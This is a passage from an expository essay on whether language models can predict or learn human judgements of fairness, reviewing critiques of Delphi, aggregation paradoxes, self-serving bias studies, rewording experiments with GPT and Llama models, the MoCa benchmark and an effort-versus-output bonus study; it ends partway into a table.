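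Adjusting an average also does not show how much people disagree. A shopkeeper deciding whether to raise prices would want to know whether a corrected rating of "somewhat unfair" means that everybody finds the rise somewhat unfair, or that most people find it outrageous while a few see nothing wrong with it.

A correction fitted to one kind of act may not suit another. The scenarios in these studies range from rudeness to serious violence, and a model that exaggerates people's judgements of violence may exaggerate more, less or not at all when it predicts their judgements of wage cuts. Researchers can find out only by collecting people's ratings of wages, prices and bonuses and comparing them with the model's.

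## The view that predicting verdicts is not learning a value

If researchers solved the calibration problem, a model could predict exactly what share of people would call any wage cut or bonus unfair, as a very good opinion poll would. Some critics doubt that such a model would have learned fairness as a value. They argue that a poll cannot settle what is fair, that people's verdicts can fall short of their own standards, that a model can reach the usual verdict for irrelevant reasons, and that success on familiar text may not carry over to new cases. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

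### From what people think to what is fair

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to any averaging of moral judgements in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a later version of *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They contrast it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean guess came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because each guess was an estimate of an actual weight, so the high guesses offset the low ones. Moral questions have no answer that anyone can check in this way, and Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat them like the ox's weight. If 82 percent of people object to a higher price for a snow shovel, no measurement can show whether they are right.

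Majorities have also held views that later generations found indefensible, such as that slavery was acceptable. In parts of Europe, most people are still prejudiced against Roma. Societies change such views through debate and dissent. A model that turns today's verdicts into a standard gives weight to the majority without allowing that debate, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy". Nobody answers for its output, either. A crowdworker who calls a pay cut fair can give reasons, but when a model combines thousands of crowdworkers' answers to produce a verdict on a case none of them saw, an employee who disagrees has nobody to argue with.

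Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi describes people's moral views neutrally. Its outputs included the judgements that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which concern health and religious rules. They argue that anyone who offers a model as a tool for describing moral views should compare it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments.

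Majority votes distort the description further. Delphi's developers graded its answers by the majority view of three people. If 82 percent of a population object to an act, the chance that most members of a random panel of three will object is

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91

and for a panel of 101 it is practically 1. A model that learned from such votes would treat a contested case as nearly unanimous.

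Majority votes on related questions can even contradict one another. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, raise this problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002. Suppose three people agree that cancelling a bonus is unfair only if the firm had promised it and could afford it, but disagree about the facts:

| Person | Had the firm promised it? | Could the firm afford it? | Was cancelling it unfair? |
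|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | yes | yes | yes |
| Emil | yes | no | no |
| Farah | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the majority's answers break the rule that all three accept.

Jiang and colleagues reply that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country, and the social scientists who run it don't mean to tell anyone what to think. Jiang and colleagues also regard conflicting judgements as a normal starting point for ethics, as conflicting measurements are for science. Philosophers begin with intuitions that disagree, then adjust both intuitions and principles until they fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium.

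A forecast of people's answers is much closer to a survey than a bare verdict like Delphi's. Reporting the share of people who give each answer also avoids the contradiction in the bonus example, because two-thirds can believe there was a promise and two-thirds that the firm could pay, while one-third call the cancellation unfair. The appeal to reflective equilibrium is limited because Delphi supplies judgements but, as its developers acknowledge, does not reconcile them as the method requires. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects more generally that attempts to compute ethics by this method are misguided unless they also analyse the moral concepts involved.

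Even a model that reported shares might influence people. Jiang and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, according to which people are more likely to say others should avoid an act if they believe most people avoid it. Opinion polls could have the same effect, so this is a reason to be careful about publishing forecasts, but hardly an argument against learning to make them.

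### Verdicts that people would take back

People's ideas of fairness shift with their own interests, often without their noticing. Messick and Sentis (1979), in *Fairness and Preference*, asked students how much someone should get for ten hours of work when another person had got $25 for seven hours of the same job. Students who imagined having worked seven hours said about $30 on average, while those who imagined having worked ten said about $35. Many answers reflected either equal pay, which gives $25, or an equal hourly rate, which gives about $35.70. Both rules are reasonable, and the students tended to prefer the one that favoured them.

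*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments about a lawsuit. Participants played either an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000 or the driver being sued. Both sides read the same case file and could earn a bonus by guessing what a real judge had awarded. The motorcyclists' guesses still averaged about $15,000 higher than the drivers', and the settlement they considered fair averaged about $18,000 higher. In another experiment, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the file. Of these pairs, 6 percent failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start.

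We can see that something went wrong without a theory of justice, because the roles were assigned at random and hardly anyone would say that who plays the motorcyclist affects what settlement is fair. But the averages don't show which side was further off, or who would have changed their mind. In a further experiment, the researchers told participants about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent.

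A model that learns from the verdicts of interested parties will learn their bias too. Some researchers therefore propose to learn what people would judge on reflection. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which inspired Delphi, counted only considered judgements, which people make after looking into the facts, with nothing to gain from the answer, and which they would repeat on another occasion. Crowdworkers who judge a one-line description usually have nothing to gain but have hardly any facts to look into.

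Jiang and colleagues mention critics who doubt the competence of such judges, and they cite evidence that people's intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. This evidence is more reassuring about bias in the choice of judges than about haste, because people from every group can make the same hasty judgement.

Text records few reflective judgements. People tend to write about a dispute while they are angry, and seldom write again to say they have changed their minds. The texts that weigh both sides carefully, such as appeal rulings, come mostly from professionals, not lay people. Many of the situations in Delphi's largest source of training data came from online forums and an advice column. The crowdworkers who judged these situations had no stake in the outcome, but they were often relying on an account written by someone who did.

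Defenders of prediction can answer part of this objection. A model could predict separately what a worker, an employer and an onlooker will say. An employer who wants to know whether a worker will feel cheated needs the worker's view, bias included. Researchers could also collect reflective judgements by having people read both sides, list the weaknesses of their own position and judge again a week later. They might not need many, since Delphi reached most of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of its training data. Reflective judgements may be harder to learn, however.

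The researchers would still have to decide what counts as reflection. Someone who hears the employer's case first may reach a different view from someone who hears it last, and neither order is obviously the right one. Two people could also think about Messick and Sentis's question for a week and still disagree over whether equal pay or an equal hourly rate is fairer. The model would then have to predict a range of reflective judgements, much as it now has to predict a range of ordinary ones.

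### The right verdict for the wrong reason

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

Suppose a manager withholds Chloe's bonus because she complained about safety, and two models classify this as unfair. One model responds to the retaliation, and the other only to the word "withholds". Their verdicts may match on hundreds of similar cases. But if the manager withholds the bonus for a day because Chloe gave the wrong bank details, only the second model will classify this as unfair.

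Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't remove the problem, because its training text contains the usual arguments as well as the usual verdicts. Two other difficulties are that moral decisions depend on many considerations whose relevance changes with context, and that a model with users around the world has to deal with different moral views. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which are designed to make a model fail, with tests for positive evidence of competence.

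The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that calls for such evidence. A hospital cannot test a model on every combination of patients in advance, so it needs some reason to trust the model on combinations it has not tested. Haas and colleagues argue that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

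Existing tests provide little evidence of this kind. Snoswell and colleagues counted what the 69 papers in their survey had done:

| What the researchers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Asked models for verdicts | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for reasons | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
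| Tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |
| Tested whether the stated reasons were the real basis of the verdict | 0 |

Almost all the cases were short descriptions that already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues say that picking out those facts is 99 percent of the work, so the cases test a model only on the last 1 percent. The figures are rhetorical, but the problem is real. If the warehouse manager asked a model to divide the bonus, the fact that Chloe had spent weeks training new staff might appear in one email among hundreds, and the model would have to pick it out itself.

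Snoswell and colleagues would also stop treating the majority's answer as the truth, since reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. These are good standards for a model that gives moral advice, but they suit a model that forecasts people's verdicts less well, because a forecast should be judged against the answers people give.

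Some newer tests grade the reasoning itself. Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *MoReBench* that models' results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well they reasoned about moral questions, and that models favoured some moral theories over others.

A defender of prediction can reply that a wrong reason eventually produces a wrong forecast. If a model reacts to the word "withholds", a sufficiently varied set of cases will expose it. If no set of cases could reveal a difference between the model's verdicts and people's, someone who only wants forecasts doesn't need to know how the model arrives at them. Weak tests also don't show that models are incompetent. Lazar, who co-wrote the survey that criticises the tests, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current systems are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human, and thinks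 they clearly acquire some deep moral understanding from learning to predict text.

How strong this reply is depends on how many cases researchers can test. If each of the ten kinds of factor listed earlier could take only three values, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A test with a few hundred clear cases covers less than 1 percent of them, and probably the most familiar ones. Evidence that a model weighs the factors themselves would be a reason to trust it on the untested combinations.

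### Similar text and similar meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and her co-authors give a reason to expect language models to make errors on new cases. A machine-learning system can be expected to generalise when new data resemble its training data, for instance because both come from the same source. A language model receives text as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They conclude that it should do well on sequences that look like familiar ones, but that it should not be expected to generalise to new sequences just because their meaning is familiar.

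Two sentences can easily be alike in wording or in meaning without being alike in both. "The manager paid Chloe what he owed her" and "The manager paid Chloe half what he owed her" differ by one word, yet only the second describes a wrong. "Her boss settled up with her in full" shares almost no words with the first sentence and means nearly the same. Schröder and colleagues accept that developers also train models on human feedback, but point out that the input still consists of tokens. They add that psychologists run a study because they don't know how people will respond to something new, so a model that is reliable only on text similar to its training data would fail on the new cases for which psychologists most need it.

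This argument establishes less than it seems to. Human readers also receive only marks on a page, and which texts they treat as alike depends on what they have learned to do with them. To predict how the story about Chloe continues, a model must distinguish full payment from half payment, because half payment is much more likely to lead to a quarrel. Training therefore rewards a model for separating texts by meaning, at least where the meaning affects what people write next. Schröder and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees that a model will generalise over meaning, and whether a particular model does so has to be tested experimentally. They also note that larger models make fewer of the classic mistakes with negations and opposites.

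In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw error-free examples of human behaviour at will and must find a program, no larger than a set size, that responds to situations as people do. The program only has to beat chance by more than a negligible margin. They prove that a method which could always find such a program in a feasible amount of time would also solve NP-hard problems, for which computer scientists know no feasible general method.

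The proof that the engineer's task is infeasible depends on NP-hard problems having no feasible solution, which nearly all experts believe. A more questionable assumption is that the method must work for any pattern that might connect situations with behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy objected in 2024 that van Rooij's team had not justified this assumption. Human behaviour follows only some of these patterns, and a learning system's built-in tendencies may happen to suit them. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also NP-hard, but delivery companies still plan good routes because they don't need a method that finds the shortest route on every possible map.

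The proof is therefore compatible with approximate success on ordinary cases. Delphi did far better than chance on its test cases, so people's verdicts on such acts are not among the patterns that defeat every feasible method. Schröder and colleagues cite the proof to show that there must be inputs on which language models don't respond as people do. There probably are, but the proof doesn't identify them or show how common they are. A model that wrongly predicted people's verdict on one everyday act in a thousand would still be a very good forecaster.

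Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues argue, without relying on a theorem, that as long as a model might be wrong about a new case, researchers must check its answers against people's, and so could have used people's answers from the start. This overstates how much checking is needed. If a model correctly predicts the majority's verdict in all 200 cases drawn at random from 10,000, its error rate on the whole set is probably below 1.5 percent, and researchers don't need to survey people about the other 9,800. The argument is stronger for a new kind of case, because a random sample of old cases doesn't show how accurate the model will be on it.

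### Predictions that an experiment could check

If Talat and colleagues are right that a model's judgements reinforce norms, people who read a model's verdict of "it's unfair" before judging an act should move towards that verdict. An experimenter could show a second group a forecast that 82 percent of people object to the act, and tell a third group that the same figure came from an opinion poll. If the forecast and the poll shift opinions equally, Talat and colleagues' criticism applies to surveys as much as to models.

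Researchers could test the argument about reflection by asking people to judge a dispute as one of the parties, list the weaknesses of their own side and then judge it again. A model trained mainly on unreflective text should predict the first judgements better than the second. If it predicts both equally well, the shortage of reflective judgements in text matters less than critics suppose.

If performance is distinct from competence, models with equal scores on standard cases should differ when a familiar cue conflicts with the relevant reason, as when a punishment sounds harsh but is deserved. Experimenters could also delete the reason from a description and leave the cue. This should change a competent model's verdict but not the verdict of a model that relies on the cue.

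If Schröder and colleagues are right, models will react too little when a change of a few letters reverses the meaning of a scenario, and too much when a complete rewrite preserves it. A fair test needs both kinds of change, because a model that reacted weakly to everything would pass a test that used only rewrites with the same meaning. Neither result follows from the intractability proof, since it does not concern any particular set of scenarios.

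## Whether models respond to what happened or to how it is worded

Schröder and her co-authors ran half of such a test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using small edits that changed what happened but left most of the text unchanged.

### Thirty acts and their near-copies

The researchers took 30 of the 464 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and rewrote them in a common format beginning "Person X". They then wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words. One pair differs by a single letter, with Person X cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" or "to shave him". A group of 374 people in the United States rated either the originals or the reworded versions from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers warned them that some acts would seem bizarre and that the odd words were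 not errors.

Four models received the same instructions, along with some example scenarios and their ratings. The models were GPT-3.5; GPT-4o-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o; Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters; and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built on that Llama model. The researchers repeated each query ten times and averaged the ratings.

| | Correlation of original with reworded ratings | Average shift in points | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded |
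|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The near-perfect agreement on the originals was easy to achieve because all 30 acts are clearly good or clearly bad. People's average rating of each act was at least 1.96 points from zero. A program that rated every good act +3 and every bad act -3 would also have correlated with people's ratings at 0.99.

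People's ratings of the reworded acts had a correlation of 0.54 with their ratings of the originals. This is the baseline for the models, because a program that ignored every edit and gave each reworded act the rating people gave the original would score 0.54. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did no better. The two Llama-based models did slightly better, but with only 30 acts the difference could easily be chance.

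### Three pairs about desert and cheating

Most of the acts concern kindness, cruelty or decency, but a few involve fairness. These are the ratings for three of those pairs:

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | -1.35 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut during a marathon in order to win | -2.51 | -3.80 |
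| Running on the course during a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | -3.90 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | -2.24 | -3.80 |
| Copying a classmate's notes about an exam | -1.27 | -2.37 |

In the first pair, one word determines whether the prisoners deserve their punishment, much as "innocent" does in the sentence about the jury. People's average rating fell by almost four points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.05. The ratings alone don't show why the model's rating changed so little. It may have overlooked the word or treated any campaign on behalf of prisoners as admirable.

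GPT-4o-mini's rating of the marathon example is harder to justify. It rated running the course in order to win as slightly worse than cheating, even though every serious entrant runs to win. The most likely explanation is that the model responded to the wording, which closely resembles familiar sentences about cheats.

On the exam pair, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini's rating changed by 1.43 points, more than people's ratings did. Its rating also changed by more than a point when Person X "took" a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it, when he removed a pizza from a corpse instead of eating off it, and when he set traps for rats instead of stray cats. These four pairs account for about half of the total change in its ratings across the 30 pairs. Replacing "broke" with "took" changes one word, as does replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully", but the first edit changed the rating by 1.35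 points and the second hardly changed it at all. So even this model responded to some changes in meaning, though not others, and not just to how much text two sentences share.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the reworded acts are absurd, such as closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito, stopping one's wife from meeting aliens, or rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. The right rating for such acts isn't obvious. People disagreed more about the reworded acts than about the originals, with the standard deviation of their ratings averaging 2.2 points, up from 1.6. It was largest, at 2.93, for the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, so its average rating of -1.35 must combine strong approval with strong disapproval.

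People may also have misread some sentences. They gave an average rating of +1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which would put him in danger. Presumably many of them read "into" as "across". If so, they made the same kind of mistake that the experiment was designed to detect in models.

This disagreement doesn't account for the main result. With nearly 190 raters for each version, the averages are accurate to within about a third of a point, and people's average shift was several times larger than that. But the disagreement does make near-zero averages for nonsensical scenarios a poor standard for testing whether a model can forecast fairness judgements. A model that failed only on the mosquito and alien scenarios would still be usable in a payroll office. The failures on the prisoner and marathon scenarios are more worrying because neither scenario is absurd.

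A second explanation is that GPT-4o-mini may seldom use the middle of the scale, which would make it look insensitive whenever an edit turns a bad act into a neutral one. People's averages for the reworded acts fell within two points of zero in 28 cases out of 30, whereas GPT-4o-mini's did so only once, for the rats. The examples in the prompt could have encouraged this if their ratings were mostly extreme, and human participants had no such examples. The researchers included them following the earlier study's method, which made the comparison with that study fair, but didn't report results without them. However, avoiding the middle cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini's average never changed sign within a pair, when people's did in eight pairs.

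The general conclusion about language models has weaker support than the finding about GPT-4o-mini. After rewording, Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted more than half as much as people's, and the correlation between their original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher than people's after correction for the number of tests. For these two models, Schröder and colleagues relied on a different test, which checks whether a single line relating original to reworded ratings fits both people and the model. Separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better for both Llama and Centaur. Both models therefore responded to the rewording, but differently from people.

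### Centaur without its instructions

Centaur ended up about where Llama started, even though its developers had trained it on what people do in experiments, which should have given it an advantage. One reason may be that much of this training had little to do with morality. In one task, for example, people learn which trees grow best in which garden.

Another possible reason is that Centaur predicts partly from patterns in people's answers. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time, or deleted everything except the record of which keys the participant had pressed. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading,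 and on two when it had only the key presses.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares it to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers, which nobody will notice if the same tricks work on the exam as on the practice papers.

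Two of the three conditions are weaker evidence against Centaur than they seem. When the instructions are missing, the remaining text still reports each choice and the points it earned, so a careful reader could work out the task. And because Centaur has to predict what a participant did, if the record shows someone pressing keys other than J, it predicts best by ignoring an instruction to press J that the participant plainly wasn't following. The key-press condition is better evidence because it gave the model nothing to understand. Even so, Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text than without it in every comparison, so the content did contribute.

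Studies of fairness would benefit from the same precaution. A researcher who reports that a model predicts verdicts should also report how well it predicts them when the description omits the act. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Centaur's developers want to look inside the model for the processes behind people's decisions. They will first need to know how much of its accuracy comes from the decisions rather than the order of the answers.

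### Adding a reason to a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used newer models and edits that nobody would find absurd. Each of their 302 dilemmas offers two actions, one of which breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers varied the dilemmas in up to three ways:

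- They stated the benefit of breaking the rule: killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- They described the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' terrified screams.
- They made the people affected close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

The researchers gave every version to 22 models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 times each, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers. They measured how much the share of rule-breaking answers changed between versions. If 30 percent of a model's answers about strangers favour killing the leader, and 40 percent of its answers about family do, the shift is 10 percentage points.

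People and models moved in the same direction, towards breaking the rule. Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points, about as large as people's:

| Added to the dilemma | People | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of breaking the rule | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Suffering it would relieve | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| A close relationship | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

People, however, responded most to a relationship and least to a stated benefit, while both groups of models did the opposite. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models give priority to justifications that the text states explicitly. The instructions may also have contributed to the difference, because they told participants to go with their gut feeling, which probably favours family over weighing up benefits. The figures also come from different sets of dilemmas, 20 for people and 108 for the models.

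A stricter test is whether a model's judgements shift on the same dilemmas as people's do. The correlation between GPT-5.1's shifts and people's was 0.06 for stated benefits, 0.11 for suffering and 0.03 for relationships. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlations were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.09. The highest correlation for any model was 0.61, from a small open model that agreed with people on only 35 percent of the unaltered dilemmas. The researchers infer that whether a model agrees with people about a dilemma is largely separate from whether it responds as they do when the details change.

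The human survey is too small to support much of this. Each of its 132 participants saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people saw each version. With so few people, chance typically changes the difference between two versions by 11 or 12 points, as much as the average shift. For stated benefits, people's shifts varied between dilemmas by no more than chance would produce, so even perfect predictions might not have correlated with the measured shifts. About 200 people per version would reduce the error to 5 points.

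The difference between people and models seems clearer in some individual dilemmas. In one, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three additions changed people's judgements a lot and the models' hardly at all. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat an order inside a story as binding. In another dilemma, about whether to ban a controversial user from a social network, people's judgements changed moderately, but some models reversed their answer completely once the text mentioned the harm a ban would prevent.

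The rule against cheating, the one closest to fairness, also stands out. Stating the benefit of cheating moved the models' judgements by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 6 to 14 points for the other nine rules. The models may treat cheating as wrong whatever it achieves, or the benefits in the 27 cheating dilemmas may have been weak. The survey of people included no dilemmas about cheating, so it can't show whether people are as strict.

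These results suggest that models respond to small edits. Replacing a few words with "your family" shifted most models' judgements, and turning on step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-5.1's shifts by less than 1.5 points. But every edit in the study gave a reason to break the rule. A model that became more permissive whenever a dilemma gained a vivid detail would produce much the same numbers without weighing any reasons. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't include edits that should make no difference.

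### Changes that should not matter

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on altered versions of everyday disputes from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Superficial edits to the text changed few verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view changed many more, and changing the form of the task, such as the instructions or how the model had to answer, changed the most.

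A change in point of view might reasonably change a verdict, because a story told by the other party may invite a different reading of the same facts, and people's ideas of fairness depend on which side they imagine themselves on. But the format of the answer contains no information about what happened. If changing the format can change whom a model blames, a single verdict from a single prompt is weak evidence of how the model judges the case.

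Emotional wording can also change models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding positive emotion made seven models rate acts as more acceptable, while adding negative emotion made them rate acts as less acceptable. The additions reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts, whereas people showed no such systematic shift. The hostages' screams did move people, which is consistent with this result if people respond to suffering that an act would relieve and not to emotional wording as such.

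The more capable models in that study were less easily swayed, which suggests that some of these failures will disappear. Nobody appears to have repeated the rewording experiment with models from 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still fail on reworded acts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are so far behind the leading models that their ratings are little evidence about current ones. Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to the experiment either. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites it as a warning, alongside a study that found some models could approximate people's answers when researchers designed the prompts carefully.

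Leading models probably no longer overlook the word "rightfully", but they may still predict people's ratings poorly. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study in which training language models to be assistants made them worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation. A newer model might detect every edit but rate the act as a careful assistant would, rather than as 374 Americans did.

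### Crossing wording with meaning

To tell whether a model reads a situation or recognises a phrase, researchers need to vary the amount of changed text separately from the change in meaning. Take the sentence "The shop dismissed Omar after he stole a colleague's phone", which most people would probably consider fair. It has four kinds of variant:

| | Judgement should stay the same | Judgement should change |
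|---|---|---|
| One word changes | The shop dismissed Omar after he stole a customer's phone | The shop dismissed Omar after he found a colleague's phone |
| Most words change | Omar lost his job for pocketing a workmate's mobile | Omar lost his job for handing in a workmate's missing mobile |

A model's answers will depend on the column if it responds to what happened, and on the row if it responds to wording. The rewording experiment used only the top right cell. A model that never changes its rating cannot pass the test in all four cells, and neither can one that reacts to any new text. The test would also detect the early sentence encoder's trouble with negation.

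The sentences should describe things that happen, so that people's ratings don't mainly reflect confusion. People also need to rate every variant, because researchers can be wrong about which changes matter. Some people may think, for example, that a theft is worse when the victim is a customer. The score should compare the change in the model's rating with the change in people's ratings for each pair of sentences, since the two sets of ratings can correlate highly even if the model ignores every edit.

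Asking models what happened, as well as how fair it was, would also help. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that five models roughly reproduced some patterns in people's moral judgements of whistleblowers, but portrayed the disclosures as more public-spirited and less hostile than people did. The judgements alone would not have revealed that difference. Similarly, researchers could ask a model whether the prisoners in the campaign were guilty. A model that answers no has misread the sentence, while one that answers yes and still rates the campaign at +3.8 has understood what happened but gives guilt less weight than people do.

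## Whether models weigh the factors as people do

To measure how much weight a model gives to guilt or any other factor, researchers need stories in which one factor changes at a time, along with people's judgements of each version. Cognitive scientists had already written many such stories, and in 2023 Nie, Zhang and colleagues used those from 24 papers to build *MoCa*, the first systematic test of whether language models respond to the same factors as people.

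### Two hundred stories from psychology

Of the 206 stories, 144 come with a question about whether somebody or something caused an outcome, and 62 with a question about whether an act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered each question, and two experts labelled the factors in every story. None of the questions is directly about fairness, but people consider who caused a loss, and how, when they judge whether someone wronged them. In one story, a company lets only Lauren use a computer in the mornings and only Jane in the afternoons. Both log on at nine in the morning, and the computer crashes. It took two users to crash it, but 92 percent of people said Jane caused the crash, presumably because she had broken the rule.

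Larger and newer models generally agreed with people more often, but agreement was still low. Nie and colleagues classed the answers to each story as yes, no or ambiguous, where ambiguous meant that between 40 and 60 percent said yes. On the moral stories, GPT-4 agreed with people 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for the older RoBERTa-large. A program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47 percent, because people were split on 29 of the 62. GPT-4 did better when the split stories were left out. Given one act that most people permitted and one that most rejected, it ranked them correctly about 74 percent of the time, while RoBERTa-large did no better than guessing.

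To estimate how much a factor matters, Nie and colleagues subtracted one average from another:

effect of a factor = share of "yes" answers when it is present − share when it is absent

For example, if people permitted 60 percent of the harms that would have happened anyway and 45 percent of the avoidable ones, the effect of inevitability would be 15 points. The same calculation for each model shows where its weights depart from people's. These are the clearest differences:

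| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect and not the means to an end | More permissible | No model showed a clear preference |
| The act requires personal force, such as pushing someone | Less permissible | Only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 agreed |
| The act also saves the person who does it | More permissible | Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, leaned the other way |
| Someone broke a rule, and not just a habit | More likely to count as the cause | Two versions of GPT-3.5 gave more weight to broken habits |

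GPT-4's disagreements with people don't seem to come from misreading the stories. When the researchers asked it to explain 20 of these disagreements, it got the facts of the story right every time. After seeing a few examples, an older model named the factors in the moral stories with 71 percent accuracy, but its own judgements didn't depend on those factors the way people's did.

The named factors may not explain the gaps between people and models. The 62 moral stories came from four papers, so those that involve personal force may also differ from the rest in other ways. People and models judged the same stories, so they did respond differently to that group, but perhaps not because of the personal force.

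Later studies also find that models weigh the factors differently from people, though not always in the same direction. Nie and colleagues noticed in GPT-4's explanations that it often refused to endanger a few people to save more. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 similar dilemmas and found them much more willing than people to sacrifice one life for several. They also tried to change the weights through instructions. GPT-4's answers barely changed when they told it to treat lives as impossible to trade off against each other. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction, but it did not follow another to balance this principle against the number of lives saved.

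### Effort and output

Trolleys and hijacked planes are a long way from a bonus or a wage. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, tested something much closer to fairness at work: whether reward should follow how hard people try or how much they achieve. In an imaginary game show, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, which is the most force they can produce, and each uses some fraction of it, which is their effort:

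force = strength × effort

A contestant with a strength of 10 who exerts 30 percent effort produces a force of 3, and so does one with a strength of 5 who exerts 60 percent effort. The researchers used 55 combinations in which the two contestants had the same strength, effort or force, and asked how large a bonus each should get.

When the weaker contestant tried harder, people gave that contestant the larger bonus, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave both about the same. When effort was equal and strength differed, people paid both contestants alike, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o paid the stronger one more. When the pair lifted the box, people's bonuses correlated with effort (0.97), and GPT-4's correlated with force (0.95).

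Despite this, GPT-4's bonuses correlated with people's at 0.81 when the lift succeeded, and the correlation for its credit ratings reached 0.90. Someone who tries harder usually produces more force, so judging by effort and judging by force mostly favour the same person. The prompt gave every contestant's strength, effort and force as numbers, so the models did not have to work out who had tried harder. People also saw pictures, which may have made effort more vivid. All three models came from one company. A different prompt might also change the result, such as one saying that the contestants would work together again.

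### Two judges and five workers

Two judges can agree on many cases while weighing the factors differently. Suppose they are deciding whether it is unfair to deny a worker a bonus. Both consider *e*, how far the worker's effort is above or below the team's average, and *p*, the same measure for output. Judge A computes 2*e* + *p* and Judge B computes *e* + 2*p*. Each calls the denial unfair if the result is positive.

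| Worker | Effort | Output | Judge A | Judge B | Is denying the bonus unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
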